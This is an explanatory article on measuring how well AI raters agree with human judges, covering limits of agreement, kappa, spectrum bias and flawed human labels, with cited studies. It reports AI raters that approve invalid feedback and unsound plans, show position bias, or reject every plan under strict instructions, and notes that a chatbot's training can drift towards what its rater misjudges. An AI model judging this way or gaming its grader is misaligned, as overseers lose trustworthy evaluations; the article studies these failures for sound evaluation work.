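A rater who gives different scores to the same answer on different days can't agree closely with anyone. Bland and Altman therefore recommend measuring each method's repeatability, or how closely it reproduces its own results. They had each person blow into each meter twice. About 95% of repeat readings should fall within 43 litres per minute of each other on the standard meter and within 56 on the mini meter. Random variation of this size alone would produce limits of agreement of about ±50. The actual limits were about ±78, so the two meters must also have responded differently to particular people.

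Applying the same calculation to a person's repeated scores can show that a test of an AI rater is unfair. Suppose a person's scores for the same answer vary around their long-run average with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. An AI rater that always gave exactly that average would still have limits of agreement of ±1.6 with the person's individual scores, and would fail a tolerance of one point. If the person scored the answers twice, the two sets of scores would have limits of about ±2.2. The AI rater in the earlier example, with limits of ±2.35 after correction, would agree with this person almost as well as the person agrees with themselves.

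Human raters often disagree with each other. In *M-GATE* (2026), which tests language models in many languages, three people rated the same 300 items on a five-point scale. Pairs of raters gave the same score 51% of the time and came within one point 79% of the time. Requiring an AI rater to match one of these people on 90% of items would therefore make little sense.

Language models also vary from run to run. Claude Code marked 15 other exam papers twice, a week apart, with the same instructions. The average total hardly changed, but one paper's total changed by two marks, which is as large as the outer limit of agreement between Claude Code and AlGhamdi. Part of their disagreement may come from Claude Code's inconsistency, which averaging several runs would reduce.

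Many studies compare the AI rater with the average or majority of several people to avoid the noise in individual human scores. That gives a better estimate of what people think, but it also makes the AI rater look closer to a human than it is. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) object that software engineering studies often report agreement with one pooled human label but not how well a single person would agree with the rest of the panel. They hold one person out of the panel and compare both that person and the AI rater with the others.

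Averaging two graders' marks tends to cancel some of their individual errors, so an AI grader can be closer to that average than the graders are to each other without outperforming a human. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026), a study of two computer-science exams, two human graders marked the same 57 papers and differed by 2.12 points on average. An AI grader differed from the average of their marks by 1.95 points. If the human graders' errors were random and of similar size, a third grader like them would differ from that average by about 1.84 points, slightly less than the AI grader did.

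### Uneven differences and coarse scales

A single pair of limits of agreement is appropriate only if the differences between raters are about equally large along the whole scale, but sometimes they grow with the score. In *A generic outcome assessment of mobility capacity in neurorehabilitation*, two raters scored how well patients could move on a scale from 0 to 100. The limits of agreement were about ±0.39 times the patient's average score, so about ±8 at a score of 20 and ±23 at 60. A single pair of limits would be too wide for patients with low scores and too narrow for those with high ones.

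To check whether the differences change with the size of the score, Bland and Altman plot each difference against the average of the two readings. If the differences grow in proportion to the score, they convert the readings to logarithms and state the limits of agreement as ratios. In one of their examples, from ultrasound measurements of the heart, one method's reading was usually between 0.80 and 1.27 times the other's.

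AI raters often use scales with a fixed top and bottom, which limit how far apart two scores can be near either end. If two scores out of 10 average 9.5, they can differ by at most one point, because neither can exceed 10. A validation set of mostly excellent answers will therefore produce narrow limits of agreement that may not hold for mediocre ones.

Limits of agreement work poorly on scales with only a few steps. *Pitfalls in the statistical examination and interpretation* describes a comparison of doctors' and patients' ratings on a five-point scale. For one question, the limits were −1.02 and +1.71, and the researchers judged the upper limit too wide. But ratings on this scale can differ only by whole points, so no pair could differ by 1.71, and 96.8% of the pairs differed by one point or less.

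The limits can be equally unhelpful on a scale from 0 to 3. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4's ratings of the relevance of search results with human experts' ratings. GPT-4 rated results about 0.28 points higher on average, and the limits were roughly −2.1 and 1.62. The largest possible differences are −3 and 3, so the limits cover more than 60% of the possible range. They show that GPT-4 sometimes disagreed badly with the experts, but not how often. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* recommends the plot for continuous data, and only as a description. On a scale with four or five steps, a developer learns more from a table of how often the two raters matched exactly, differed by one step, or differed by more.

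### Whether the choice of scale affects agreement

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people and language models agree better on some grading scales than on others. Twelve graduate students and six models scored 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The items came from six standard test sets, covering tasks such as judging toxicity and summary quality. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which, unlike ordinary correlation, falls when one side scores consistently higher than the other.

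Agreement was 0.853 on the 0 to 5 scale, 0.805 on the 0 to 10 scale and 0.840 on the 0 to 100 scale. Li and colleagues conclude that 0 to 5 works best overall. But their raters could use fractions on every scale, so a 3.7 out of 5 was as precise as a 74 out of 100. The experiment therefore compared ranges of numbers and did not test whether a scale with few steps is better than one with many.

The figures also come from comparing the average of twelve people with the average of six models, and single models did worse. On the 0 to 5 scale, their agreement with the human average ranged from 0.596 for a small Mistral model to 0.816 for GPT-4o. A developer who uses one AI rater should expect a figure in that range rather than the 0.853 for the six-model average.

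The task made far more difference than the scale. On the 0 to 5 scale, the intraclass correlation between human and model scores was 0.905 for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing and 0.517 for MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chatbot conversations. Yet the average gap between the scores was slightly smaller on MT-Bench, at 8.5% of the scale compared with 10.2%. When items are of similar quality, even small differences between raters lower the intraclass correlation, a weakness Bland and Altman also found in ordinary correlation. The average gap shows how far apart the scores are, and the intraclass correlation shows whether the raters can tell better items from worse ones.

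### Agreement on yes/no verdicts

Verdicts such as "acceptable" and "unacceptable" have no average difference to calculate, so studies usually report the share on which the two raters agree. Suppose that people flag 50 of 1,000 replies as unacceptable and an AI rater flags 20, of which 10 are replies that people also flagged:

| | Humans flag | Humans accept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI rater flags | 10 | 10 | 20 |
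| AI rater accepts | 40 | 940 | 980 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

They agree on 950 replies, or 95%, although the AI rater missed 40 of the 50 replies that people flagged.

Positive agreement is the share of human-flagged replies that the AI rater also flags, here 10 of 50, or 20%. Negative agreement is the share of human-accepted replies that the AI rater also accepts, here 940 of 950, or 98.9%. They are calculated the same way as sensitivity and specificity, but the FDA reserves those terms for comparisons with a reference standard, because agreement with ordinary human labels can't show which rater is right when they differ.

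The AI rater flagged 20% of the replies that people flagged, but people flagged 50% of the replies that the AI rater flagged. A report of "positive agreement" should therefore state whether it is a percentage of the replies people flagged or of those the AI rater flagged.

The FDA advises against using overall agreement on its own. It can be high when positive agreement is very low, as in the example above, and two raters can agree but both be wrong. Overall agreement also changes with the share of positive cases, even if both raters judge as they did before. The agency recommends publishing the full table, along with positive and negative agreement and their confidence intervals. In this example, the interval for positive agreement is wide, from about 11% to 33%, because it is based on only 50 flagged replies.

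Positive agreement can change with the mix of cases. In an invented example from the FDA, a new test and an imperfect older one have a positive agreement of 90.9%. Quadrupling the number of healthy patients lowers it to 76.8%, although both tests work as before. This happens because the older test now raises more false alarms, and the new test does not repeat most of them. An AI rater could likewise seem to get worse when a developer adds harmless replies to the validation set, if people occasionally flag them by mistake.

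How researchers treat uncertain cases can change the result even more. If the AI rater had answered "unsure" on the 40 flagged replies it missed, and the researchers had dropped those replies, positive agreement would rise from 20% to 100%. The FDA suggests calculating results twice, once counting uncertain cases as positive and once as negative. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, examined 24 recent papers on AI raters and found that they rarely explained how they handled ties, refusals and other missing verdicts.

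### Kappa and agreement by chance

Kappa discounts the agreement that two raters would reach by luck. If *p*ₒ is the share of items on which they agree and *p*ₑ the share on which they would agree by chance, then

kappa = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

In the example, people flag 5% of replies and the AI rater flags 2%. If both flagged replies at random at these rates, they would both flag the same reply 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.1% of the time and both accept it 0.95 × 0.98 = 93.1% of the time, so chance agreement is 93.2%. Kappa is (0.95 − 0.932) / (1 − 0.932), or about 0.26, well below the raw agreement of 95%. Kappa is zero for a rater that accepts everything.

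Kappa is not a fixed property of a rater either, because it depends on how common each verdict is. Here is what happens to an AI rater with a positive agreement of 80% and a negative agreement of 95% as the share of flagged replies falls:

| Share of replies that humans flag | Overall agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87.5% | 0.75 |
| 10% | 93.5% | 0.68 |
| 2% | 94.7% | 0.36 |

Overall agreement rises while kappa falls by half. By the common labels AlGhamdi uses, kappa would drop from "substantial" to "fair" agreement. A developer who tests an AI rater on equal numbers of good and bad replies should expect a lower kappa on real traffic, where bad replies are rare.

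Similarly, in the exam study, Claude Code and AlGhamdi gave exactly the same mark to 60% of students on each of two questions, but kappa was only 0.15 on one, about refresh rates, and 0.65 on the other, which asked students to weigh two explanations. (AlGhamdi used a version of kappa that gives more weight to larger disagreements.) The most likely reason is that students' marks on the refresh-rate question varied little, so chance alone would have brought the two markers close together.

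Kappa also can't distinguish a rater that misses too much from one that flags too much. The FDA gives results for two imaginary tests on 572 patients. Test A picks up 40 of the 59 patients that an older test found positive and raises one extra alarm. Test B picks up 40 of 41 such patients and raises 19 extra alarms. Both tests have an overall agreement of 96.5% and a kappa of 0.78, but a doctor would have good reason to prefer B if the condition were serious. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore recommend reporting the full table alongside any single coefficient.

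They also warn against reporting several correlation coefficients as if each were further evidence. Papers often do this with the Pearson, Spearman, Kendall and Matthews correlations, which are all the same number for yes/no verdicts. In the 1,000-reply example that number is 0.29, slightly higher than kappa, because kappa is also lowered by the difference between the 20 replies the AI rater flagged and the 50 that people flagged.

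No single value of kappa is good enough for every task, so it helps to compare an AI rater's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) reports a favourable case, in which five experts and a set of AI raters judged 135 attempts to discover scientific laws. When they judged whether an attempt relied on memorised knowledge, kappa was 0.77 between the AI rater and the experts' combined label, and 0.62 to 0.88 between pairs of experts. A combined label is easier to agree with than a single expert, but the AI raters also agreed well with individual experts, with kappas of 0.66 to 0.88.

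### Twenty-one AI raters on three benchmarks

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) compared 21 AI raters from nine providers, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They collected about 541,000 verdicts on three benchmarks. MT-Bench has 2,391 pairs of answers that human experts compared, with ties allowed. JudgeBench has 350 items with objectively correct answers, in subjects such as mathematics and coding. RewardBench has 2,981 pairs, each with a better and a worse answer.

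On MT-Bench, raw agreement with the experts ranged from 79% to 85%, while kappa ranged from 0.38 to 0.51. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, with raw agreement of 85%. Raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every AI rater. The average gap was about 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench.

Norman and colleagues attribute the gap on MT-Bench to chance agreement, which they put at about one third because there are three possible verdicts. But at that level of chance agreement, a raw agreement of 85% would give a kappa of 0.78. The rest of the gap probably comes from pairs that the experts called a tie, which the raw figure leaves out and kappa seems to include. A kappa of 0.51 corresponds to agreement on about 67% of all pairs. The AI raters probably agreed with people on about 85% of the pairs where people had a preference, and much less often on whether either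 answer was better.

The ranking of the AI raters depended heavily on the benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro took the top two places on both MT-Bench and JudgeBench, but Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench and the second-lowest on JudgeBench. The raters' kappas were close together on MT-Bench but ranged from 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench. Agreement with people's preferences was thus a poor guide to whether a model could recognise a correct answer, at least for the weaker models.

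An AI rater must be consistent to agree closely with a human, but consistency doesn't guarantee agreement. The study's title refers to raters that are consistent but judge badly. Norman and colleagues ran 17 of the models several times on the same items. Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent on MT-Bench, scoring 0.992 out of 1. It also had the strongest position bias, favouring one position in about 69% of its verdicts. Swapping the two answers changed its verdict on 19% of MT-Bench pairs and 37% of JudgeBench pairs, and its kappa on JudgeBench was only 0.29. Gemini 2.5 Flash combined high consistency with a milder position bias.

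Agreement among AI raters doesn't guarantee that they agree with humans. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compared two small models with human raters and found correlations of only 0.28 and 0.34. The two models' scores correlated more closely with each other than with the human scores.

More encouragingly, Norman and colleagues found almost no relationship between an answer's length and the verdict, with correlations below 0.011 for all 21 models. Earlier studies had found a strong preference for longer answers. The researchers tested only one set of instructions on one benchmark, so the bias may persist elsewhere. They also turned off or limited the models' reasoning, and the models might agree with people more often when they can reason at length.

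### Raters that accept too much

AI raters are often much more accurate on one kind of verdict than on the other. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Each model then judged whether each piece of feedback from all 14 was valid. Human experts checked the feedback from six of the models, spending an estimated 200 hours on five of those models. They found that about 7.5% of the feedback they checked was invalid because it suggested something incorrect or referred to code that wasn't there.

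Most of the models accepted more than 96% of the feedback that the experts considered valid, but they typically rejected less than 25% of the feedback that the experts considered invalid. Jain and colleagues call this agreeableness bias, and note that Thakur and colleagues had observed the same tendency in *Judging the Judges* (2024).

Because invalid feedback is rare, overall agreement can be high even when an AI rater misses most of it. A rater that accepted 96% of the valid feedback and rejected 25% of the invalid feedback would agree with the experts 91% of the time, with a kappa of about 0.24. Accepting all the feedback would give 92.5% agreement.

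Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most critical model, catching 53.5% of the invalid feedback but accepting only 83.8% of the valid feedback. Because so little of the feedback in the set was invalid, its overall agreement would be about 82%, lower than the lenient models'. A developer who chose a rater by overall agreement would therefore reject the one that caught the most invalid feedback.

In estimating how much of one model's feedback was valid, the worst single rater was off by 17.6 percentage points. Combining the models by majority vote cut the largest error to 14.8 points, and to 4.8 after Jain and colleagues repaired missing and badly formatted verdicts, but the vote still caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting feedback whenever at least four of the 14 models objected worked better. On the repaired data, this lowered the largest error to 2.8 points, but it still caught only 30.9%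 of the invalid feedback.

Leniency also makes it harder to tell good models from bad ones. The experts judged 95.4% of Claude Opus 3's feedback valid, compared with 86.5% of GPT-4's. The AI rater that accepts 96% of valid feedback and rejects 25% of invalid feedback would judge about 95% and 93% valid, shrinking the gap from nearly nine percentage points to less than two.

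## Spectrum bias on easy and hard items

An agreement figure measures how one rater did on one set of items. If the items in the validation set are easier than those the AI rater will judge in use, the figure will be too high, even if the developer calculated it correctly.

Spectrum bias is a medical research term for a misleading estimate of a test's accuracy, caused by a difference between the case mix in the study and the case mix in actual use. The case mix, or spectrum, is the proportion of easy, hard and borderline items.

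David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein described the problem in 1978, in *Problems of Spectrum and Bias in Evaluating the Efficacy of Diagnostic Tests*. Their best-known example was a blood test for carcinoembryonic antigen, a protein that many bowel tumours release. The test looked very accurate in early studies, where most of the cancer patients had advanced disease. It missed many more patients when researchers later tried it on people with small, early tumours. Doctors most wanted to find these patients, because early tumours are easier to cure.

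Lijmer, Mol and colleagues measured the size of the effect in *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests* (1999). Some of the studies they reviewed tested people known to be sick and a separate group of healthy people, while others tested the ordinary mix of patients who come to a clinic with symptoms. The first kind of study overestimated the diagnostic odds ratio about threefold. This ratio is the odds of a positive result in sick people divided by the odds in healthy people. A test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity has a ratio of 4 ÷ 0.25, or 16. Tripling it to 48 would make the test appear to have about 87% sensitivity and 87% specificity. Differences between the two study designs other than case mix may have contributed to the threefold figure.

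### Case mix and prevalence

A change in case mix differs from a change in how common the condition is. The AI rater in the first worked example caught 80% of unacceptable replies. Suppose it catches 95% of the blatant ones, such as open insults, but only 35% of the subtle ones, such as a wrong drug dose in an otherwise careful answer. If three quarters of the bad replies are blatant, its overall sensitivity is 0.75 × 95% + 0.25 × 35% = 80%.

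If bad replies then fall from 10% of traffic to 2%, and three quarters of them are still blatant, sensitivity stays at 80%. A larger share of the rater's "unacceptable" marks will be false alarms, and the developer can calculate that share from the new percentage. If bad replies instead remain at 10% of traffic but three quarters of them are subtle, sensitivity drops to 50%. The developer can't predict this drop without knowing how well the rater does on each kind of reply.

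The two changes often occur together. For example, a filter that removes open insults makes bad replies rarer and the remaining ones subtler on average.

### Leaving out the difficult middle

The FDA warns against studies that evaluate a diagnostic test only on very healthy people and people with severe disease. These studies make the test look better than it is because they omit intermediate cases, which are usually harder to diagnose. The agency recommends including patients from the whole range of disease, from different demographic groups, and with other medical conditions that could make the test give a wrong result.

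For an AI rater, the intermediate cases are replies that come close to breaking a rule. The confusing conditions are features that make a harmless reply look harmful, such as frank discussion of overdoses in a reply to a nurse.

People who build test sets for AI raters often leave out borderline cases on purpose, because clear cases have more reliable labels. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) built *SoundnessBench* to test whether language models can recognise a badly designed study before anyone runs it. They started with 35,209 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and extracted the research plan, without the results, from each paper they kept. They called a plan sound if the paper's reviewers had given it an average soundness score of at least 3, and unsound if the average was 2 or lower. They dropped everything in between, along with papers on which the reviewers disagreed widely,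 which left 1,099 plans.

Even on these relatively clear cases, 12 language models approved an average of 74% of the unsound plans. The reviewers had a slight advantage over the models because they had read the full papers, including the results. But when 12 researchers judged 327 of the plans from the same limited material as the models, one researcher per plan, the models still approved 64.8% of the plans the researchers considered unsound.

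Ho and colleagues then told the models to reject a plan unless it was clearly strong. Wrongful approvals dropped to 19.9%, but the models now approved only 36.2% of the sound plans, down from 91.8%. GPT-5.4 rejected every plan. The stricter instructions mostly made the models reject more plans, without making them better at telling sound plans from flawed ones. The benchmark also has no middling plans, and a research group choosing among its own ideas would have many of them to judge.

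### How the case mix changes an agreement figure

Suppose an AI rater agrees with people on 98% of easy items and 60% of hard ones. The developer's validation set is 90% easy, so the rater's overall agreement is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 60%, or about 94%. If the developer then uses the same rater on a review queue in which 80% of the items are hard, agreement falls to 0.2 × 98% + 0.8 × 60%, or about 68%, even though the rater has not changed.

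The validation set could also lead the developer to choose the wrong rater. Here is the same rater next to one that does slightly worse on easy items and much better on hard ones:

| | Easy items | Hard items | Validation set (90% easy) | Review queue (80% hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 98% | 60% | 94% | 68% |
| Rater B | 94% | 80% | 93% | 83% |

Rater A wins narrowly on the validation set and loses by 15 percentage points in the queue.

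A developer who knows the agreement on each kind of item and the case mix of the queue can calculate the 68% in advance. But an easy validation set contains little information about hard items, because only 20 items in a set of 200 are hard. Agreement on 12 of those 20 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 39% to 78%, so agreement in the queue could be anywhere from 51% to 82%. The overall figure of 94% would still look precise, with a margin of error of about three points.

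### Why hard items reach the rater

Developers tend to use cheaper methods for the obvious cases. A list of banned words catches crude abuse, and running a program shows whether it crashes, so they have little reason to ask a language model about either. The remaining items need judgment. Users are also more likely to appeal a borderline decision than an obvious one, and staff escalate the cases that puzzle them.

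The case mix also shifts as chatbots improve. A better chatbot makes fewer blatant mistakes, so its remaining mistakes are harder to spot, and two of its replies to the same prompt are more likely to be close in quality. Similarly, the first round of cancer screening finds many large tumours that have been growing for years, while later rounds find mostly small ones.

If 20% of comparisons are hard to judge for one version of a chatbot and 60% are for the next, Rater A's agreement with people falls from 90% to 75%. A developer who keeps using the old validation set will not notice, because agreement on that set stays at 90%. A developer who checks fresh samples will see the decline but may wrongly conclude that the rater has got worse. Training can also push a chatbot's replies towards whatever its rater misjudges, which makes the fresh items even harder.

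### Hard pairs with known answers

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) designed *JudgeBench* to test AI raters only on hard items. They argued that people often can't label such items reliably, because crowdworkers checking a difficult proof under time pressure may prefer the answer that is longer or sounds more plausible. So they used questions with known answers.

To find hard pairs, GPT-4o answered each question several times. Questions it always got right or always got wrong were discarded, and each remaining question supplied one correct and one incorrect answer. The reasoning was that a model that can't answer a question consistently will also have trouble telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Since the same model wrote both answers, a rater couldn't rely on differences in style. The rater saw each pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as wrong.

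When JudgeBench came out in 2024, many strong models, including GPT-4o, did only slightly better than guessing on it. Raters have improved much since then. Norman and colleagues found kappas of 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench, which correspond to about 64% to 94% correct verdicts when there are two equally likely answers.

The same 350 pairs are therefore easy for one rater and hard for another. Tan and colleagues expected a smaller effect of this kind, because they had selected the questions based on GPT-4o's failures, which could make the set especially hard for GPT-4o. A developer can't label items "hard" permanently, and a set that was hard for the raters of 2024 is little help in finding where the best raters of 2026 fail.

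### Telling the best systems apart

Labels that are good enough to separate strong systems from weak ones may not be good enough to separate strong systems from each other. In *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, Otero, Parapar and Barreiro (2025) examined this in web search, where researchers rank competing systems by how many relevant results they return. They compared rankings based on human labels with rankings based on GPT-4's labels, using systems from five annual contests from 2019 to 2023, each with between 35 and 100 entries.

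Across all the systems, the two rankings looked similar. Their rank correlation was between 0.80 and 0.90 on NDCG, a common measure of search quality, meaning they put about 90% to 95% of pairs of systems in the same order. On average precision, another measure, the correlation was between 0.62 and 0.85.

Most of those pairs are easy, because one system is much better than the other. Otero and colleagues therefore also used a statistic that concentrates on the first three or four places and runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical lists. Across the five years, it ranged from 0.11 to 0.52 when systems were ranked by average precision and from 0.54 to 0.97 when they were ranked by NDCG, so GPT-4 identified the leaders well in some years and poorly in others. Some systems moved more than 40 places.

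GPT-4's labels also produced statistically significant differences in 36% to 72% of the system pairs that had none under the human labels, depending on the year and the measure, even when both rankings used the same number of queries.

One weakness of this comparison is that the people and GPT-4 labelled different queries. Two sets of human labels on different queries would not have produced identical rankings either, and Otero and colleagues did not measure how much of the reshuffling came from the difference in queries. GPT-4 is also an old model. But the basic problem applies to any developer who compares a new chatbot with the previous version. Both are good systems, and a high correlation across dozens of systems of very uneven quality gives little assurance that the AI rater will rank two good ones correctly.

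### Judging research proposals

Some of the hardest judgments have no answer key. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested whether language models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. They wanted to know because, if AI systems are to take over safety research, something has to pick the proposals worth pursuing.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each set of three alone, then discussed their scores with a partner and revised them.

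The researchers hardly agreed at first. When a researcher preferred one proposal to another, researchers outside their discussion pair shared that preference only 53% of the time. Discussion alone did not raise agreement, which was 49% across all revised preferences. Agreement was 68% for revised preferences held with "strong" confidence.

Baig and colleagues built the benchmark only from those strong-confidence preferences, required a gap of at least two points between the scores, and limited each proposal to ten pairs. This left 92 pairs, on which they estimate that researchers agree with the labels 77% of the time. TASTE leaves out most of the cases that people found difficult. This was reasonable, because a label that other experts support half the time can't show whether a model is right. But the 77% applies to unusually clear cases and is far above the rate at which these researchers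 agreed about proposals in general.

The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the label on 60% of the pairs, and the worst matched it on 41%. With 92 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the best score is about 50% to 70%, so it is only just distinguishable from guessing. The uncertainty is probably larger than this, because the 92 pairs contain only 50 different proposals.

Choosing the best of 19 models also favours lucky ones. If 19 raters guessed at random on 92 pairs, the best of them would typically score almost 60%. Fable 5 may have done more than guess, since its score is an average over two versions of the instructions and rose from 48% to 60% as the model reasoned more. Most of the other models did not improve consistently when they reasoned for longer.

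The human figure is uncertain too. For many pairs, no single outside researcher had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues combined scores from different people. On the 50 pairs where one researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%. The gap between 60% and 77% is also a gap between models that judged alone and researchers who had talked the proposals over with a colleague.

Models released after Fable 5 did no better. Kimi K3 scored 59%, Claude Opus 5 scored 51% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol scored 48%. The margins of error are about ten points either way, so these scores are weak evidence for ranking the three models.

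These scores contrast sharply with how well the best models now do research when they can see whether it worked. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) had models and 24 human experts work on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model designed the experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model interpreted the results. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same score as the best human attempt in less than half the computing time, though the confidence interval for its advantage is wide (1.15 to 4.37 times).

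The two benchmarks measure different skills. In TasteVal a model can try something, see the outcome and adjust, and the final score is objective, while in TASTE it has to predict a preference from text alone. Still, both test judgment about research, so a developer might reasonably have expected a model that does well on one to do well on the other. Items with checkable answers are the easiest to put in a validation set, but good results on them may not carry over to items that nobody can check.

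### When people disagree too

A reasonable defence of AI raters is that people also disagree about hard items. If two people agree with each other on only 62% of them, an AI rater that agrees with people on 60% is doing nearly as well as anyone could expect. But this defence depends on knowing how often people agree with each other on the hard items specifically, which many validation studies don't report.

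The table compares rater A with two imaginary groups of people. Within each group, people agree on 98% of easy items, but on hard items they agree on 62% in one group and 90% in the other.

| | Hard items | Validation set (90% easy) | Review queue (80% hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A and a person | 60% | 94% | 68% |
| Two people, if hard items divide them | 62% | 94% | 69% |
| Two people, if they can settle hard items | 90% | 97% | 92% |

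On the validation set, the rater is at most three points behind the people in either group, which a developer might accept. In the queue, it is one point behind the first group and 24 points behind the second.

In TASTE, human disagreement explains little of the models' poor results. Baig and colleagues separated the 63 pairs on which most of the outside researchers' scores supported the label from the 16 on which most opposed it. If the models had failed mainly because the labels were debatable, they should have done much better on the 63. But Fable 5 scored 64% on the 63 and 56% on the 16, and the second-best model, Kimi K3, scored 57% and 56%. These figures are rough because there are so few pairs, but neither model came close to matching the researchers, even on the 63.

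The models also failed on different items from the ones people disagreed on. In 18 of the 92 pairs, both proposals answered the same research question. The researchers agreed with the labels 82% of the time on these pairs and 76% on the rest. When the models could see the question, Fable 5 scored 31% on these 18 pairs and 69% on the others, and most of the other models also scored below chance on the 18.

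Baig and colleagues traced much of this to a systematic error. The models often focused on how well a proposal answered the question, although the instructions told them not to. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on these pairs by 17 percentage points on average. The problem was not apparent from the overall score of 60%, and the researchers saw it only after dividing the pairs into types.

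People also sometimes disagree about items that do have a right answer. Baig and colleagues used Fable 5 to sort 129 disagreements from the recorded discussions by their main cause. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal. In another 9%, one did not know about relevant earlier work, and in 6% the text had confused both. More care or better information could resolve most of those. The larger groups were harder to settle. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about how a technique would work, and in 21% they weighted qualities such as importance and novelty differently.

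Even if an AI rater disagrees with people no more often than people disagree with each other, its errors may be systematic, in which case repeating the ratings would not remove them.

### Choosing difficulty levels

The remedy for spectrum bias is to report the AI rater's agreement with people separately for each level of difficulty, along with the number of items and the agreement between people at each level. Readers with a different mix of easy and hard items can then recalculate the overall figure. The FDA also recommends separate results for relevant subgroups of patients. Separate figures also help a developer find out why overall agreement is falling. If agreement is steady at each level, the items have become harder. A fall within a level means that something about the rater or the items in that level has changed.

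Treating the items the AI rater is confident about as easy would hide its worst errors. A model that picks the wrong proposal in two out of three pairs of a certain type is probably following a rule that doesn't fit them, and it may well report high confidence, so those pairs would count as easy. The levels would also change with every new rater, so the developer could not compare two raters on the same hard items. Sorting items by whether the rater agreed with people is even worse, because agreement would always be 100% in one group and 0% in the other.

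Better choices rest on information that does not come from the rater under test:

- **Features of the item.** The developer can record the language, the topic, or whether both answers come from the same model. TASTE's division between proposals for the same question and for different questions was of this kind.
- **The item's history.** Items that users appealed or staff escalated are likely to be harder than a random sample of traffic.
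- **Other models' results.** JudgeBench selected questions that GPT-4o answered inconsistently. The model used for this should not be the rater itself.
- **Human difficulty.** People can report their confidence, or the developer can measure how often they disagree.

When a developer uses human disagreement to sort items by difficulty, the people who define the levels should not also supply the labels for the comparison. Suppose three people judge each item, and the developer calls an item hard if they split two to one. Averaged over the three possible pairs, two people will then agree on exactly a third of the hard items, whatever their ability. An AI rater that always sided with the majority would agree with a randomly chosen one of the three on two thirds of those items and look far better than a person. To avoid this, the developer can have two people sort the items into levels and use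 two others for the comparison.

The developer should also define the levels before looking at the AI rater's results, because with enough ways of dividing the items, some groups will look bad and others good by chance.

Each level needs enough items for a useful estimate. At 60% agreement, it takes about 92 items to get within ten percentage points of the true figure and about 370 to get within five. A random sample from an easy set would waste most of the labelling effort. Only 30 of 300 items would be hard, so the margin of error on those would be about 18 points. If the developer instead chooses 150 of each, the margin on the hard items shrinks to about eight points.

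The plain average over those 300 items, 79%, would then be meaningless, because the developer chose to make half the sample hard. The developer has to weight each level's result by that level's share of the real queue. If 80% of the queue is hard, this gives 68% again, now with a margin of about six points. To find the shares, someone has to sort a random sample of the queue into the same levels, and repeat this whenever the chatbot changes.

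## When the human label is wrong

Most validation studies count disagreements between a person and an AI rater against the AI rater, but sometimes the person is wrong. For *IMProofBench* (2025), a benchmark of research-level mathematics, several people graded the same AI-written solutions. Some graders marked a solution wrong because they did not know that a theorem it relied on exists and applies. An AI rater that knew the theorem would have correctly disagreed with them.

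Medical researchers would call these grades an imperfect reference standard. They may be the best comparison available, but they contain errors that distort every figure calculated against them.

### Why agreement does not measure accuracy

Suppose people who judge replies as acceptable or unacceptable are right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. Two of them are both right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of replies and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they agree on 82%. A perfect AI rater agrees with a person on the 90% of replies that the person judges correctly. An AI rater that copies one person's judgments, including the mistakes, agrees with that person on 100%.

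The copy looks ten points better than the perfect rater, although it is wrong on a tenth of the replies. Comparing it with a second person would reveal the errors, because the two would agree on only 82% of replies. But that check fails if both people make the mistakes the AI rater has learned, as they might if they followed the same flawed instructions.

Lower agreement is just as hard to interpret. Suppose a person labels 90% of replies correctly and an AI rater agrees with them on 90%. The AI rater might be perfect, or it might repeat all the person's mistakes and add an equal number of its own, which would make it right on only 80%. In general, if the person is right on a share *h* of items and the AI rater disagrees with them on a share *d* no larger than the person's error rate, the AI rater's accuracy can be anything from *h* − *d* to *h* + *d*. Collecting more labels of the same kind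 does not narrow this range. When a new test agrees poorly with an old one, it may be better or worse, and the FDA warns that there is "no statistical solution" to finding out which.

*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared an automatic grader of mathematical proofs with human experts on 840 solutions. The grader showed some ability to notice details that experts might overlook. It also missed some high-level logical errors and marked some unconventional but correct proofs too harshly.

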